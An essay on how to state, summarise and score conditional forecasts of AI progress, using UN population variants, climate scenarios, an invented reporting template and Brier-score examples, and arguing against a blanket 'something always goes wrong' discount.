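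The United Nations publishes a central projection of the world's population, along with high and low variants in which women have on average half a child more or fewer. In the 2022 edition, the variants for 2100 ranged from about 7 billion people to nearly 15 billion. They show what would happen if fertility in every country differed from the central projection in the same direction for decades, which is very unlikely. The variants have no probabilities attached, though readers can easily mistake them for the range of likely outcomes.

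The UN also runs simulations based on how much fertility and life expectancy have varied in the past. In the same edition, these gave a 95% chance of a population between 8.9 and 12.4 billion. Because the UN publishes both the variants and the simulations, readers can see the effect of one assumption and the likely range. This range is also conditional, because the simulations don't include a nuclear war or a pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19.

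Climate scientists deliberately left probabilities out of their emissions scenarios. In 2001 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers would have to guess the probabilities. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, so nobody can assign them probabilities as if they were physical quantities. The current disagreement about AI slowdowns is similar.

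The scenarios let scientists compare their climate models without first agreeing about future policy. But many other readers guessed how likely each one was, as Schneider had feared. Researchers and journalists often described RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, as "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading, because the scenario required an increasingly implausible expansion of coal use. People could easily misread a forecast of the fastest feasible AI progress in the same way, since it also describes one end of a range.

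### When the qualifier gets lost

Forecasters sometimes drop qualifiers when they summarise their results. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute showed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel three descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer by itself.

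In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) pointed out that this summary dropped the words "best matching". Panellists have to choose one of the three descriptions, so "slow" could win even if AI hardly improved. Bouchard added that a share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who thinks a volcano has a 51% chance of erupting by 2050 might predict that 100% of volcanologists will then say it erupted, because nearly all of them will agree about what happened.

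The same answer can also reflect very different beliefs. One expert may be sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another may see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will, which also averages to 23%.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, agreed to restore "best matching" but defended presenting the answers as probabilities. Murphy explained that asking about the panel's future votes makes it possible to reward accurate answers. By early December the institute had changed its summary to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate but hard to follow. The institute could have avoided the problem by asking one question for the probability that readers want and another about the panel's votes for scoring.

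In November 2026, summaries of an AI Futures Project forecast left out its condition. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The headline gives the year without the assumption. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Twelve days later, Tadepalli (2026) quoted that range in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, but summarized it as "they predict superintelligence in 2027". That summary omits the condition and presents a roughly even chance as an unqualified prediction.

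The August forecast assumed that AI would develop as fast as is feasible, while the November forecast assumed no deliberate slowdown. A war that closed Taiwan's chip factories would break the first assumption but not the second, so read literally, only the November forecast has to allow for such a war.

Later corrections may not reach the people who saw the original forecast. More than seven months after publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. Many news outlets had already reported the scenario as a precise prediction. In *Broad timelines*, Ord expects some people to treat the forecasters' whole view as discredited if 2027 passes without incident.

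### A reporting template

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by publishing a short table with the forecast. The one below describes an invented forecast.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Milestone | By 31 December 2031, an AI system on public sale completes at least 90% of a fixed set of month-long software projects |
| Condition | In every year from 2027 to 2031, world shipments of AI chips, measured by total computing power, are at least half of the previous year's |
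| Chance that the condition fails | 20% |
| Estimate if it holds | 70% |
| Estimate if it fails | 40% |
| Unconditional forecast | 64% |
| Date of forecast | 5 December 2026 |

The unconditional forecast comes from the mixture formula (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40%). The estimate if the condition fails is well above zero because the milestone might arrive before the shortage, or companies might reach it with the chips they already have.

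The condition covers any event that halves chip shipments, whether a war, a pandemic or a collapse in AI investment. The forecaster should also name the source that will be used to settle the forecast, and a substitute in case it disappears. A survey of forecasts for 2025, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion. OpenAI removed that risk category in April 2025, so the question could not be answered.

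In a headline or summary, the forecaster should give the unconditional figure first, as in "64% by the end of 2031, or 70% if there is no severe chip shortage". Someone who repeats only the first figure will then still give the forecaster's actual view, rather than a probability that assumes no severe shortage.

A forecast for a single deadline also leaves out much of the distribution. Ord converts Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top experts into American presidential terms. It gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Officials plan around terms, so these figures are probably more useful to them than a median. The template can have a column for each deadline, but the chance that the condition fails must be higher for later deadlines.

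The date matters because forecasts go out of date quickly. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's researchers would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, after new estimates of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, all the forecasters in the group expected it in 2027.

### Scoring and void forecasts

The Brier score, a common way to score a probability, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens (0.3²) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7²). Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

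If the condition fails, the conditional forecast gets no score, because it applied only to futures in which the condition held. This rule is fair, but a forecaster who set a vague condition can excuse almost any miss by claiming the condition failed.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 90% chance of arriving by a certain date "if no major disruption occurs", and only five arrive. The average Brier score is 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. The forecaster then argues that a recession was a major disruption and voids the forecasts for four missing milestones that it delayed. Five of the remaining six milestones arrived, so the average score improves to 0.14. But if the recession counts as a major disruption, the condition also failed for the five milestones that arrived, and those forecasts should be void too.

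To prevent this, someone should decide whether the condition failed without considering whether the milestone arrived, and should do so for successes as well as misses. The condition's wording also matters, because a forecaster whose prediction for 2026 failed could call the Iran war, the export-control order on Anthropic's models or the fall in chip shares a major disruption. Under the template's condition, none of them would count unless chip shipments halved.

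Whether AI has progressed "as fast as is technically feasible" is especially hard to check, because nobody can observe how fast it could have developed. A late milestone may itself look like evidence that something slowed AI down. The AI 2027 group hasn't used this argument to excuse late milestones. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of their scenario's pace, and they later revised that estimate to about 75%. But readers should be able to check a forecast without relying on the forecasters' candor.

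A condition about effects, such as "no shock delays AI by a year", makes it easier to calculate an unconditional forecast, but nobody can observe the delay directly. A condition about events is easier to check, so it is usually better for a forecast that someone intends to score, even though it will sometimes void the forecast because of an event that made no difference.

A conditional forecast is void if its condition isn't met, so the best protection is to publish an unconditional forecast as well. The table gives the Brier scores for each figure in the template.

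| Result by the end of 2031 | If the condition holds (70%) | If it fails (40%) | Unconditional (64%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition holds, milestone arrives | 0.09 | Void | 0.13 |
| Condition holds, no milestone | 0.49 | Void | 0.41 |
| Condition fails, milestone arrives | Void | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Condition fails, no milestone | Void | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The 20% chance that the condition fails is also a forecast, and it scores 0.04 if the condition holds and 0.64 if it fails. The scorer has to wait until the end of 2031 to settle the conditional forecasts, even if the milestone arrives in 2028, because the condition covers the whole period. Settling them as soon as the milestone arrived would favour early arrivals, as in the previous section's "came first" example.

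One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Twenty are stronger evidence, but if they all share a condition, one war could void them all, and they are then a single test of the forecaster's estimate of war risk. Bernanke found the same problem with central banks, whose forecasts had all become much less accurate after the pandemic and the rise in energy prices. This suggests that shared shocks caused more of the errors than anything particular to one bank. Coroneo (2026), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, found that the Bank of England's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks, despite their large recent errors. Scores for forecasts about AI are likewise more informative when compared with other forecasters' scores on the same questions.

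Forecasters can still learn from a void forecast. Bernanke wants the Bank to use scenarios to work out how much of a past error came from its assumptions and how much from its judgement. In an invented example, a forecasting model predicts that AI will score 90 on a test by the end of 2028 if computing power triples every year. A chip shortage slows that growth, and the actual score is 75. If the forecaster reruns the model with the actual growth in computing power and gets 80, the shortage explains ten of the fifteen missing points and errors in the model explain the other five.

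This check can also rule out a wrong assumption as the excuse for a bad forecast. The Bank of England's rate reached 5.25% in August 2023, as markets had expected the previous November, so the assumed peak in interest rates can't explain why the recession that followed was shorter and milder than forecast. A large fall in gas prices is a more likely reason.

### Disruption is not a reason for a general discount

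Recent AI forecasts have mostly predicted too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

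Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most, but often still too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a major open mathematical problem was around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

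There are exceptions. Todd's forecast for AI companies' revenue, $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, may prove too high. The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse were mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, and their median forecasts for 2025 were mixed:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
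| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These results provide few independent pieces of evidence. Todd attributes much of the error to one question, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Many forecasts that assumed it would partly fade were too low together, and they could be too high together if progress slows.

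The results also come from a period in which no disruption seriously interrupted the supply of chips or money. A forecaster can therefore use them to adjust the estimate for undisrupted years. They provide almost no evidence about the chance of a war over Taiwan or its effects, so they are not a reason to change the estimated chance of disruption.

In the template, allowing for disruption lowers the forecast from 70% to 64%. If the forecaster's past predictions have been too slow, it might be reasonable to raise the estimates to 80% for the case where the condition holds and 50% for the case where it fails. The unconditional forecast is then 74%, which is above the original 70% even though it allows for disruption.

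Someone who adds two years because "something always goes wrong" can't make these adjustments separately. A correction for a particular disruption also shrinks as the danger passes. If 2029 ends without a war over Taiwan, the forecaster can remove the risk for the years up to then. With a general two-year discount, the forecaster can't tell when to stop applying it.
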